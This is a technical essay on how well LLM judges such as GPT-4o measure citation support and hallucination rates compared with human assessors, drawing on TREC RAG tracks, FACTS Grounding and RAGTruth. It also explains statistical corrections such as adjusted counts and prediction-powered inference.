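GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.2% in late March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results. That is two points above the best score of December 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the full suite. GPT-5.2 is closely related to one of the two judges, so its lead raises the same question as GPT-5's score.

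The panel may have changed again without a new version number. TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models* reports that from 1 December 2026 Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If Kaggle uses the same service for its Gemini 2.5 Flash judge, a different judge now scores new models. A difference of a few points between an old and a new model could then come from the change of judge, unless Kaggle rescores the old responses.

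### Human labels for responses, but not for systems

The human evidence for the leaderboard covers only individual responses, with about 400 labelled for the first panel, 320 for the second, and 450 for the check on evasive answers. The judges' agreement with the human labels is modest. The counts for version 2 imply a kappa of 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32 for GPT-5. The figures for both panels are probably a little too favourable, because Jacovi and colleagues chose the first panel's prompts using the same responses on which they measured accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues did the same when choosing the judges and prompts for version 2.

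Newer judges may do better. *DocScope* (2026), a separate benchmark for long documents, compared judges' labels of factual consistency with human labels. Kappa was 0.77 for GPT-5.4, 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen's kappa fell by 0.05 when the model judged several items in one prompt. The judges labelled single facts, which is easier than finding one unsupported claim in a long response, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for FACTS Grounding.

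Neither FACTS paper breaks its human labels down by system or ranks systems by them, so it is unknown how many pairs of systems the leaderboard orders differently than human raters would. The 320 labeled responses would be too few to tell anyway. If they came equally from 15 models, each model would have about 21, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 35 points between two models. In version 2, even second place and second-to-last are only about 34 points apart.

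## GPT-4o and human assessors on 45 systems at TREC 2024

Unlike the FACTS papers, an experiment at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests run by the US standards institute NIST, produced a human ranking of systems. Trained NIST assessors and GPT-4o judged the same citations in answers from 45 systems, and their judgments produced very similar rankings. This result is the best evidence so far that a checker can rank systems much as people do.

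### The task and the scores

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with human assessors on 45 systems. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and writes an answer from them. The questions, which TREC calls topics, came from Bing's search logs and needed long answers. One was how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. The systems drew on a collection of 113 million web passages and had to cite passages for each sentence they wrote.

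A judge compared each sentence with the first passage it cites and chose "full support" if the passage supports everything in the sentence, "partial support" if it supports some of it, or "no support" if it supports none of it. GPT-4o received one passage at a time. Its prompt suggested putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence, which closely resembles the test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed.

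Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision is the average over the citations, and weighted recall is the average over all sentences, including those without a citation. Thakur and colleagues give an example with three sentences. The first has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has none:

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

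weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Precision ignores the third sentence, while recall counts it as a failure.

The assessors labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch on 22 topics. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 sentences and either kept or changed it.

### Labels that often differ, rankings that rarely do

These are the labels from scratch, as percentages of the 6,742 sentences:

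| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: full** | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| **Assessor: partial** | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| **Assessor: none** | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label for only 56% of the sentences, partly because the scale has three levels. If "partial" and "none" both count as unsupported, agreement rises to 74%, with a TPR of 75% and a TNR of 73%. That is still no better than the 2024 checkers did on LLM-AggreFact.

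The system rankings agree much better. The kappas in this table follow from the published percentages, and the taus come from a shorter paper on the same data, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025).

| Assessors' method | Same label | Kappa | Tau, precision | Tau, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 56% | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Editing GPT-4o's labels | 72% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

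The 45 systems form 990 pairs. At a tau of 0.79, the two rankings put about 100 of those pairs, or one in ten, in opposite order. At a tau of 0.88, the number is just under 60. Editing brought the labels closer together but moved the rankings further apart, so agreement on labels is a poor guide to agreement on rankings.

The rankings agree so well partly because much of the disagreement on labels comes from GPT-4o being more lenient than the assessors. GPT-4o chose a higher label than the assessor for 31% of the sentences and a lower one for 13%. Its average score was 0.64, compared with the assessors' 0.53. If GPT-4o scored every system 0.11 higher than the assessors did, the order wouldn't change.

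The remaining disagreements largely average out. Each system has about 150 labelled sentences. If the disagreements were spread randomly over the systems, the difference between GPT-4o's score and the assessors' score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 across systems. In the published scores, it is about 0.04 without one outlier, webis-manual, to which GPT-4o gave a precision of 0.70 and the assessors no more than 0.13. The published tables list answers of about 14 sentences for the first score and fewer than two for the second, so the two scores may cover different sentences. The assessors' precision scores run from 0.79 for the best system to 0.13 near the bottom, so an error of 0.04 can swap neighbouring systems but has little effect on the overall ranking. For single answers, which have only a few sentences to average over, tau for precision is just 0.47.

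GPT-4o also separates the systems better than its sentence labels would suggest. Its average scores for the systems range from 0.16 to 0.87, a slightly wider spread than the assessors'. On individual sentences, it averages 0.85 where the assessors chose "full" and 0.39 where they chose "none". If those two averages were the same for every system, GPT-4o's gap between the best and worst systems would be only about half the assessors' gap. Perhaps weak systems cite plainly irrelevant passages, which GPT-4o easily rejects. Or many of the mismatched labels may be assessors' mistakes, which lower the agreement on sentences but largely cancel out in a system's average.

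### The order near the top

With systems this far apart, a high tau is fairly easy to achieve. The six systems in most of Godbole and Jia's datasets gave lower and less stable correlations. The top of the list is a harder test, and closer to the comparisons that developers make. This table takes the ten systems that the assessors scored highest and counts how many of their 45 pairs GPT-4o inverts:

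| Labels and score | Gap between first and tenth | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, precision | 0.15 | 4 |
| From scratch, recall | 0.24 | 4 |
| Edited, precision | 0.08 | 21 |
| Edited, recall | 0.15 | 10 |

Compared with the labels assessors made from scratch, GPT-4o reverses the assessors' order for 9% of pairs among the top ten systems and about 6% among all 45. Among the top 20 by precision, it reverses 25 of 190 pairs, which gives a tau of 0.74. Compared with the edited labels, its precision ranking among the top systems is close to random, although tau for all 45 is 0.79.

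However, first and tenth place in the edited top ten are only 0.08 apart, and two equally good systems with 100 to 150 labelled sentences each would typically differ by 0.04 to 0.05 by chance. The assessors' own order is therefore doubtful, and 14 topics are too few to show whether GPT-4o ranked these systems wrongly.

Some inversions are larger. The assessors scored ginger_top_5 above ICL-mistral, at 0.37 and 0.27, but GPT-4o scored it lower, at 0.42 and 0.45. Even without webis-manual, GPT-4o's precision scores exceed the assessors' by 0.01 to 0.19, depending on the system.

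GPT-4o doesn't seem to have favoured its own writing. Two teams each submitted a pair of systems that, judging by their names, differ only in the language model that wrote the answers. In both pairs, the human assessors working from scratch scored the GPT-4o version higher on precision, while GPT-4o scored the other version higher, though the differences were small.

Another task at the same conference, in which a tool called UMBRELA prompted a language model to judge whether passages were relevant to queries, gives a more worrying result. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found that tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the assessors' was 0.89 over 75 retrieval systems but only 0.51 among the top 20. Their evidence has the same weakness as the edited labels, since the assessors covered only 27 queries and nobody calculated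 margins of error.

### A third opinion on 537 disagreements

When GPT-4o and an assessor disagree, the assessor isn't necessarily right. Thakur and colleagues took about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch. They also had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, label the same disagreements using GPT-4o's prompt.

| | Same label as GPT-4o | Same label as assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with assessor |
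|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Third person, from-scratch topics** | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| **Third person, edited topics** | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| **Llama, from-scratch topics** | | | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| **Llama, edited topics** | | | 0.46 | −0.06 |

The third person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor. Some of the assessors' mistakes were plain, such as choosing "no support" for a statement that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the cited passage gives both ages as 19. Thakur and colleagues think that assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o made different kinds of mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a sentence, treating police and security specialists as the same thing, or choosing "partial" when the passage only had a similar theme.

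The kappas look worse for the assessors than they are. A kappa near zero normally means chance agreement, but this sample contains only sentences on which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed, so anyone who matches one of them has to contradict the other. The kappas therefore show which of the two the third person sided with, not how often that person would agree with an assessor on ordinary sentences.

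GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed on 44% of the from-scratch labels, and on these the third person agreed with GPT-4o 20 percentage points more often than with the assessor. On the other 56%, GPT-4o and the assessor gave the same label, so the third person agreed with both equally often. Over all sentences, the third person would therefore agree with GPT-4o roughly 9 points more often than with the assessor (0.44 × 20).

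The third person may have sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors partly because that person was lenient. In the 537 cases, the assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, and the third person chose "full support" half the time. A lenient reader will side with the more lenient of two judges, whether or not that judge read the passage more carefully. There was only one such reader, so we can't tell how typical these choices are.

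Llama agreed with GPT-4o much more consistently than the third person did. If GPT-4o had been right in these disputes, a careful person should have agreed with it about as often as Llama did. More likely, the two models share a tendency, such as choosing "partial" whenever the passage is on the right subject. Both chose "partial" for about half of these sentences. Llama's agreement is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o was correct.

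### What GPT-4o's label does to the assessor

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Before the experiment, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that a model's labels and explanations may mislead assessors, but also suggested that assessors could catch the model's errors.

The edited labels fit anchoring well, since the easiest choice in an unclear case is to leave GPT-4o's label as it is. Agreement rose in borderline cases. The share of sentences that GPT-4o labelled "partial" and the assessor labelled "none" fell from 15.1% without editing to 8.5% with it, while the share that both labelled "partial" rose from 11.9% to 18.7%. Outright contradictions, where one chose "full" and the other "none", were about as common with editing (7.6%) as without it (7.4%).

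Alternatively, GPT-4o's label may have made the assessors look again and find support they would otherwise have missed. Thakur and colleagues suggest that assessors who edited labels accepted GPT-4o's choice unless it was an obvious mistake. If so, the third person should usually have agreed with the assessors when they overruled GPT-4o, but did so only 37% of the time.

The two methods also covered different topics, which may explain part of the rise from 56% to 72%. A cleaner experiment would give two groups of assessors the same sentences and show only one group GPT-4o's labels, with some deliberately wrong labels mixed in.

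Until someone does that, the from-scratch result is the one to rely on. Many dataset builders save money by having people correct a model's labels. If the model's labels strongly anchor those people's judgments, the dataset will overstate that model's accuracy as a checker, and probably that of similar models too.

### What the scores leave out

A system could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, but the assessors had time to check only the first, so GPT-4o also checked only the first. If the first passage doesn't support the sentence but the second fully does, the sentence still gets "no support". A team could therefore improve its score just by reordering its citations. Both rankings could also be wrong about which system's sentences are best supported when all citations are counted. The rule doesn't explain why the two rankings agree, because it applied to both judges.

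Some of the agreement on recall is automatic, because a sentence without a citation counts as "no support" for both judges without either having to read it. One system, neurag, left many sentences uncited, so its from-scratch score was lower for recall than for precision with both the assessors (0.40 versus 0.64) and GPT-4o (0.46 versus 0.74).

A high support score also doesn't make an answer useful. In the 2025 round of the track, assessors gave the best support score, 0.84, to a system called no-llm-refined. In a separate test of how many essential facts each answer contained, the same system scored 6%, the lowest of the 20 systems that assessors scored entirely by hand.

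### The 2025 round and newer judges

In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with longer, more complicated requests. The judge was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and human assessors covered 17 topics. Both again checked only the first citation. Upadhyay and colleagues report high correlations between the two sets of system scores and call the model a reliable substitute for assessors when scoring whole systems.

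Among the ten systems with the highest human precision, GPT-OSS ordered only 2 of 45 pairs differently from the assessors. First and tenth place were 0.23 apart, so this was an easier test than the edited labels of 2024. GPT-OSS was also more lenient than the assessors, especially for lg_nt_q4d12l3_c. That system ranked 21st of 55 by the assessors' labels, with a precision of 0.49, but sixth by GPT-OSS's labels, with 0.80. Checking only the assessors' top ten would miss such a case because the system isn't among them. Anyone who uses a checker to pick a winner should also have people label the systems it ranks highest.

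Results on related tasks are mixed. In another TREC 2025 track, on helping readers judge how trustworthy a news article is, an automatic judge reached a tau of 0.87 for reports and 0.68 for suggested questions (*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers*, 2026). *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with rankings from human votes on which answer was better. The median tau was 0.67, below the target of 0.8 that the researchers had set in advance, and the values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. A majority vote of the judges reached 0.78, lower than the best single judges. With only nine systems, random disagreement could have produced any of these values.

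TREC now has a project for testing the judges. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) ran some simple judges on the 2025 systems. On the RAG track's test of essential facts, the best judge's ranking had a tau of 0.51 with the official ranking. A version of tau that gives more weight to the top places was only 0.33. These judges rated whole answers for relevance, so the low correlations don't contradict the results on support.

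Farzi and colleagues also tested an automatic judge of citation support, on a track whose official support scores come from another automatic judge. One judge used Llama 3.1 and the other Llama 3.3. The tau between them was 0.47, so they ordered about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to the different Llama versions and different ways of combining the labels. The two judges disagreed far more than GPT-4o and the NIST assessors did, even though they shared a model family and a task.

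### Should a model replace the assessors?

The main argument for replacing human assessors with LLM judges is cost. Assessing a typical TREC track takes about six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). Cheap labels also allow more topics. If 14 topics are too few to separate two good systems, a slightly biased LLM judge on 300 topics may order them better than human assessors can on 14. The third opinion also suggests that the assessors' labels are not a gold standard. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative for judging support.

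One TREC track has already used GPT-5 to judge answers that its organizers had planned to have assessors label. The 2025 task was to predict which language models can answer a question. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST supplied correct answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared the models' responses with them.

Clarke and Dietz object that a judge stops working once developers build it into their systems. One team deliberately built a 2024 retrieval system this way. They had GPT-4o grade passages from many searches and submitted the passages in order of grade. The system ranked fifth by the automatic labels and 28th by the assessors' labels.

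They then simulated every system sorting its results with UMBRELA, the judge that scored them. The systems also improved by human labels, so using the judge this way isn't cheating. But tau among the top 60 fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was negative. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA and between 0.68 and 0.72 with the assessors.

The same could happen with support. A system could write several versions of each sentence and keep one that GPT-4o labels "full support". Its answers would probably improve at first. After that, most of the remaining errors would be ones GPT-4o fails to detect, and the system's score would be close to perfect regardless of how the assessors labeled its sentences.

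*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) proposes the more modest aim of reducing human assessors' work without replacing them. For instance, assessors could judge the leading systems and leave the obviously weak ones to the model.

No second group of assessors relabelled all the sentences, so nobody knows how closely two human rankings of these 45 systems would match. If two human rankings also had a tau of about 0.88, GPT-4o would be as good as another assessor for ranking these systems. Even then, the result would apply only to systems whose developers had not tuned them to score well with GPT-4o.

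## Correcting a checker's error rates with human labels

At TREC 2024, GPT-4o scored most systems higher than the human assessors did. A team that has human labels for some outputs can measure such a bias and correct for it. Whether the correction helps depends on how the team calculates it and which systems' outputs people labelled.

### Three corrections tested on RAGTruth

Godbole and Jia tried to correct the error rates that Bespoke reports on the four parts of RAGTruth. They used the human labels for one of the six systems to work out a correction, then applied it to the other five. They repeated this with each system in turn as the labelled one.

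Adjusted counts, the simplest of the three methods they tried, uses the labels to estimate the checker's TPR and TNR. It then solves the earlier formula for the reported rate to get the true one:

true rate = (reported rate − (1 − TPR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If a checker with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% reports an error rate of 16%, the true rate is (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 10%. The method sets results below 0% to 0% and results above 100% to 100%.

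Zero-bias tuning moves the checker's threshold instead. Suppose people find 100 unsupported claims among 1,000 from the labelled system. The team sets the threshold so that the checker also flags 100. If only 60 of those are really unsupported, the 40 false alarms offset the 40 unsupported claims that the checker misses. The team then uses the same threshold for the other systems.

Accuracy tuning also moves the threshold, but to wherever balanced accuracy is highest on the labelled system.

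The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between the estimated error rates and those from human labels. The estimates in the last row, which isn't from Godbole and Jia, don't use the checker and give every system the same error rate as the labelled one.

| Method | CNN summaries | Recent news | MARCO | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.9 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Adjusted counts | 15.3 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 26.9 |
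| Zero-bias tuning | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy tuning | 14.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| Labelled system's rate for all | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 12.3 |

Zero-bias tuning is the only method that helps on all four parts. On MARCO, though, it is only slightly better than ignoring the checker, so nearly all of its accuracy there comes from the human labels.

Tuning a checker's threshold for balanced accuracy fails because this metric weights TPR and TNR equally even when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose a new threshold raises the TNR by 10 points and lowers the TPR by 8, which improves balanced accuracy by one point. For a system with a true error rate of 5%, the reported error rate would rise by 8.1 points, almost entirely because of new false alarms.

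Zero-bias tuning makes the reported error rate right for the labelled system but pulls all other reported rates toward that one. In the example with 1,000 claims, the new threshold has a TPR of 95.6% and a TNR of 60%. With those values, the checker would report 15.6% for a system with a true error rate of 20%, and 5.6% for one with a true rate of 2%. The method also needs a checker that outputs a score, and many LLM judges don't output one.

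### Why the best system is a poor one to label

Adjusted counts did badly mostly when the human labels were for outputs from GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4, the two systems with the fewest errors. When they were for outputs from the Llama and Mistral models, adjusted counts reduced the average error on three of the four parts of RAGTruth. On Yelp, for instance, the error fell from about 14 points to 12.

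When a system makes few errors, the team has few unsupported claims from which to estimate the TNR, and a wrong TNR distorts the result. In the example above, a team that estimated the TNR at 50% instead of 70% would divide by 0.40 and estimate the true rate at 15% instead of 10%.

The real estimates were much further off than that. On the CNN summaries, people found only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims unsupported. The resulting errors imply that Godbole and Jia estimated the TNR at about 17%, although Bespoke caught 63% of unsupported claims over all systems. With a TNR of 17%, the formula multiplies every other system's rate by nearly seven. For Llama-2-7B, the correction raised Bespoke's rate from 17.9% to 100%, while the human figure is 13.5%.

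On MARCO, when GPT-4's claims were the ones labelled, the correction must have reported an error rate of 0% for all five other systems. Its average error, 5.6 points, equals the average of their true error rates, and its largest error, 8.4 points, equals the highest of those rates. The small average error is therefore not evidence that the correction worked. The published rates are consistent with two unsupported claims among about 345 from GPT-4. If Bespoke missed both, its estimated TNR was zero, which makes the formula's denominator negative and every corrected rate 0%.

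Besides the small numbers, another reason may be that a stronger model's errors are subtler and harder to catch. On Yelp, the results imply that Bespoke caught about half of GPT-3.5-turbo's unsupported claims, compared with 82% over all systems. If subtler errors are the reason, having people label more of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims would make the TNR estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for the Llama models.

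Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating adjusted counts on the system with the lowest error rate. A team can't always follow this advice, because it may not know which system has the lowest rate until people have labelled claims from all of them.

### One correction can't repair a wrong order

The adjusted counts method subtracts the same number from every system's rate and divides by the same number. For any checker that does better than guessing, this leaves the order of the systems unchanged, apart from ties at 0% or 100%. If the checker ranks two systems in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and widens the gap between them.

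The earlier example of a copying and a paraphrasing system illustrates this. The checker's TPR was 95% on the first and 85% on the second, with a TNR of 70% on both. A team that uses the average TPR of 90% for both gets these results, in percent:

| | True rate | Reported rate | Corrected with a TPR of 90% | Corrected with its own TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying system** | 10.0 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
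| **Paraphrasing system** | 8.0 | 19.4 | 15.7 | 8.0 |

The shared correction widens a false gap from 8 points to 13. A shared threshold could change how the systems rank, because it changes which claims the checker flags, but the new ranking isn't necessarily better.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. The judge, Mistral Large, graded answers to exam questions whose true answers are known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's grades put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. With adjusted counts and one shared set of labels, Qwen's lead grew to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49.

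The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Adjusting for the two models separately removed the false lead, but the interval then ran from Qwen ahead by 64 points to Gemma ahead by 53, because dividing by a J close to zero magnifies sampling error.

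A shared correction can exaggerate the gap between two systems even when J looks similar for both. On mathematics questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with human labels for the system in question and uses the checker to get more precise estimates from them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) as a general way to combine a small labelled sample with many machine predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the predictions' accuracy.

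For an error rate, the estimate is

human rate on the labelled claims + w × (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate on the labelled claims)

where w is a weight, equal to 1 in the original method. Suppose a system has written 10,000 claims and the checker flags 16% of them. People label a random 300 and find 33 unsupported, or 11%. The checker flags 51 of those 300, or 17%. The labelled claims therefore seem to be slightly worse than average, and the estimate becomes 11% + (16% − 17%), or 10%.

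The checker's errors cancel because they affect its rate on the 300 labelled claims and its rate on the full 10,000 in the same way. For example, if it wrongly rejects paraphrases, it does so in both sets. This works only if the labelled claims are a random sample of that system's claims.

A poor checker can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing the weight w from the data. The weight is near 1 when the checker's labels closely follow the human ones, and near 0 when the checker's labels are useless, which leaves the human rate as the estimate. In the example, w would be about 0.4 for a checker with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, so the estimate would be 11% − 0.4 × 1%, or 10.6%.

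Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for adjusted counts, which makes it possible to compare the methods. Their interval allows for two kinds of chance, in the checker's reported rate and in the estimates of its TPR and TNR. Written for error rates, the variance is

[r(1 − r)/n + e² × TNR(1 − TNR)/u + (1 − e)² × TPR(1 − TPR)/s] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

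where r is the reported rate over n claims, e is the corrected rate, and people have labelled u unsupported and s supported claims. These are the approximate 95% margins of error from 300 random labels for the system in the example, if its true error rate is 10%:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.4 points |
| Adjusted counts | ±6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | ±3.9 points |
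| Prediction-powered inference, tuned w | ±3.0 points |

With this checker, adjusted counts and the original form of prediction-powered inference are both worse than using human labels alone. Adjusted counts would need about 460 human labels to reach a margin of 5 points, compared with about 140 without the checker.

Adjusted counts can still save work, because a team can reuse one set of labels for any number of systems. Lee and colleagues point out that the adjustment remains valid even if errors are more or less common in the labelled data than in the new data, as long as the checker's TPR and TNR stay the same. Prediction-powered inference doesn't have this property. But the results on RAGTruth and Fiedler's biology questions show that TPR and TNR can change a lot from one system to another, and a team can only find out whether they do by labelling claims from each system.

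### How many labels a checker saves

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the gain from prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight. If people label n of N claims, the checker makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the checker's labels and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is only 0.24, so 300 labels do the work of about 390. With a checker that had a TPR of 98% and a TNR of 90%, ρ² would be 0.72 and the same 300 labels would do the work of about 1,000.

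Checkers in 2024 were often too weak to save much human labeling. For GPT-4-turbo on the interview summaries, the TPR and TNR imply a ρ² of about 0.22, so adding its verdicts to 100 human labels would give an estimate at most as precise as one from 128 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, the level at which adding the judge had about the same effect in simulations as having 1.5 times as many human labels, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

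A high ρ² is hard to reach when errors are rare. With the same TPR of 90% and TNR of 70%, ρ² falls from 0.24 at a true error rate of 10% to about 0.04 at 1%, because nearly all flags are then false alarms. For the best current systems, prediction-powered inference may therefore add little to the human labels unless the checker has a very high TPR.

### Ranking retrieval systems with ARES

*ARES*, by Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), applies prediction-powered inference to systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. It works in three steps:

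1. A language model writes questions and answers, some of them deliberately wrong, from the team's own documents.
2. These examples train three small judges. One checks whether the retrieved passage is relevant, one whether the answer is relevant, and one whether the passage supports the answer.
3. The judges score each system's output, and prediction-powered inference corrects the scores with 150 to 300 human labels.

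To test the rankings, Saad-Falcon and colleagues created nine mock systems for each of six datasets by mixing good and bad examples in known proportions. The systems were right 70% to 90% of the time, in steps of 2.5 points. Averaged over 12 rankings, Kendall's tau was 0.88 for the judges alone and 0.92 with the correction. It was 0.83 when each system was scored from 150 human labels, or 1,350 in all.

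This is impressive for 300 labels, but the test leaves out the main danger, which is that a judge's error rates may differ between systems. All nine mock systems draw on the same examples, so a judge's TPR and TNR are nearly the same for each, and even a biased judge would rank them correctly given enough data. The correction raises tau by only 0.04, which amounts to less than one more pair of systems in the right order per ranking.

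The source of the improvement is also unclear. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count one set of 300 labels for all nine systems. If every system gets the same correction, the original method adds the same number to every score, which can't change the systems' ranking.

They also ranked ten real systems, with an average tau of about 0.95. But neither this test nor the one with mock systems ranked systems by whether the passages support the answers. For that, they only estimated the overall share of supported answers on two datasets that Rashkin and colleagues had labelled. Using 200 human labels for each dataset, ARES estimated 47.8% on one, where people found 45.8%, and 83.5% on the other, where people found 85.9%. Those labels alone would typically have given an estimate within about three points of the human figure, so the result is weak evidence of how much the judge contributed.

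Tau depended heavily on the number of human labels. On one dataset, tau for passage relevance was 0.89 with 300 labels, 0.72 with 150 and 0.44 with 100. Replacing the human labels with 500 from GPT-4 lowered tau in five of six rankings. A correction based on another model's labels can only bring the judge closer to that model.

### High agreement doesn't make raw scores safe

Researchers often label a small sample, report that the judge agrees well with people, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this practice with equally good systems. On five-point ratings, false significant differences were most likely when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias toward one system becomes significant.

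With two labels, as in most fact checking, higher kappa does reduce the risk, though not to the normal 5%. Arawjo's software, evalstats, corrects nine common significance tests with prediction-powered inference. It needs at least 15 human labels to report any statistics. That is the minimum for the tests to work at all, and detecting a difference of a few points takes hundreds of labels.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that the share of identical labels, the usual measure for validating a judge, systematically overstates how well the judge tells good answers from bad. For a checker, the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) are more useful than that share or kappa, because the corrections depend on them.

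### Which claims to label

When few claims are unsupported, a random sample consists mostly of claims that are obviously supported. Stratified sampling reduces this waste by dividing the claims into groups and sampling each separately. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for validating LLM judges of search results.

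For a checker, the obvious groups are the claims it flags and the claims it passes. Here is how 100 labels from the first group and 200 from the second might turn out for the copying and paraphrasing systems:

| | Claims flagged by the checker | Unsupported among 100 flagged | Unsupported among 200 passed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying system** | 11.5% | 61 | 7 | 10.1% ± 2.5 |
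| **Paraphrasing system** | 19.4% | 29 | 6 | 8.0% ± 2.6 |

The estimate weights each group by its share of the system's claims. For the copying system, the estimate is 0.115 × 61% + 0.885 × 3.5%, or 10.1%. Without the weights, it would be 23%, because 68 of the 300 claims were unsupported.

Correcting the checker with these labels removes the copying system's false lead. The paraphrasing system is now ahead by 2.1 points, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 5.7, so this doesn't prove that it is better. For the system in the earlier table of margins, the same mix of labels would give a margin of ±2.7 points, slightly narrower than the one from prediction-powered inference with random labels.

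A team could also group claims by how much they copy from the source, since Godbole and Jia recommend checking claims at different levels of overlap. Any grouping works as long as the team samples at random within each group and knows the group's size. Labels collected for another purpose, such as customer complaints, are harder to use because nobody knows how likely each claim was to be included. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, 2026) proposes a way to combine such labels with a model's ratings, but the method needs a good model of either the ratings or how claims were selected.

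No sampling method can fix problems with the human labels. A correction moves the checker's rates toward the annotators' rates, so if the annotators missed hallucinations, as RAGTruth's did, the corrected rates will be off too. The correction also adopts the annotators' definition of an error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that many items have more than one valid rating, while the usual validation allows only one. In FaithBench, the human ranking depended on whether true information absent from the source counted as an error, and a correction would reproduce the ranking that follows from the definition used in its labels.

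### Comparing two systems

A team that wants to know which of two systems hallucinates less could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what counts as unsupported, especially for true additions, and settle the checker's prompt and threshold. Labels that helped to choose these settings shouldn't also measure how well they work.
2. Run both systems on the same inputs and run the checker on all the claims.
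3. From each system, draw flagged and passed claims at random, with about one flagged claim for every two passed.
4. Have people label the claims without seeing the checker's verdict or the system's name. The edited labels at TREC suggest that a visible verdict influences annotators. A second person should label some of the claims independently.
5. Calculate each system's weighted error rate and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. The intervals should treat claims from the same response as a group.
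6. Estimate the checker's TPR and TNR for each system with the same weights. If they are clearly different, the raw rates can't be used to compare the two systems.

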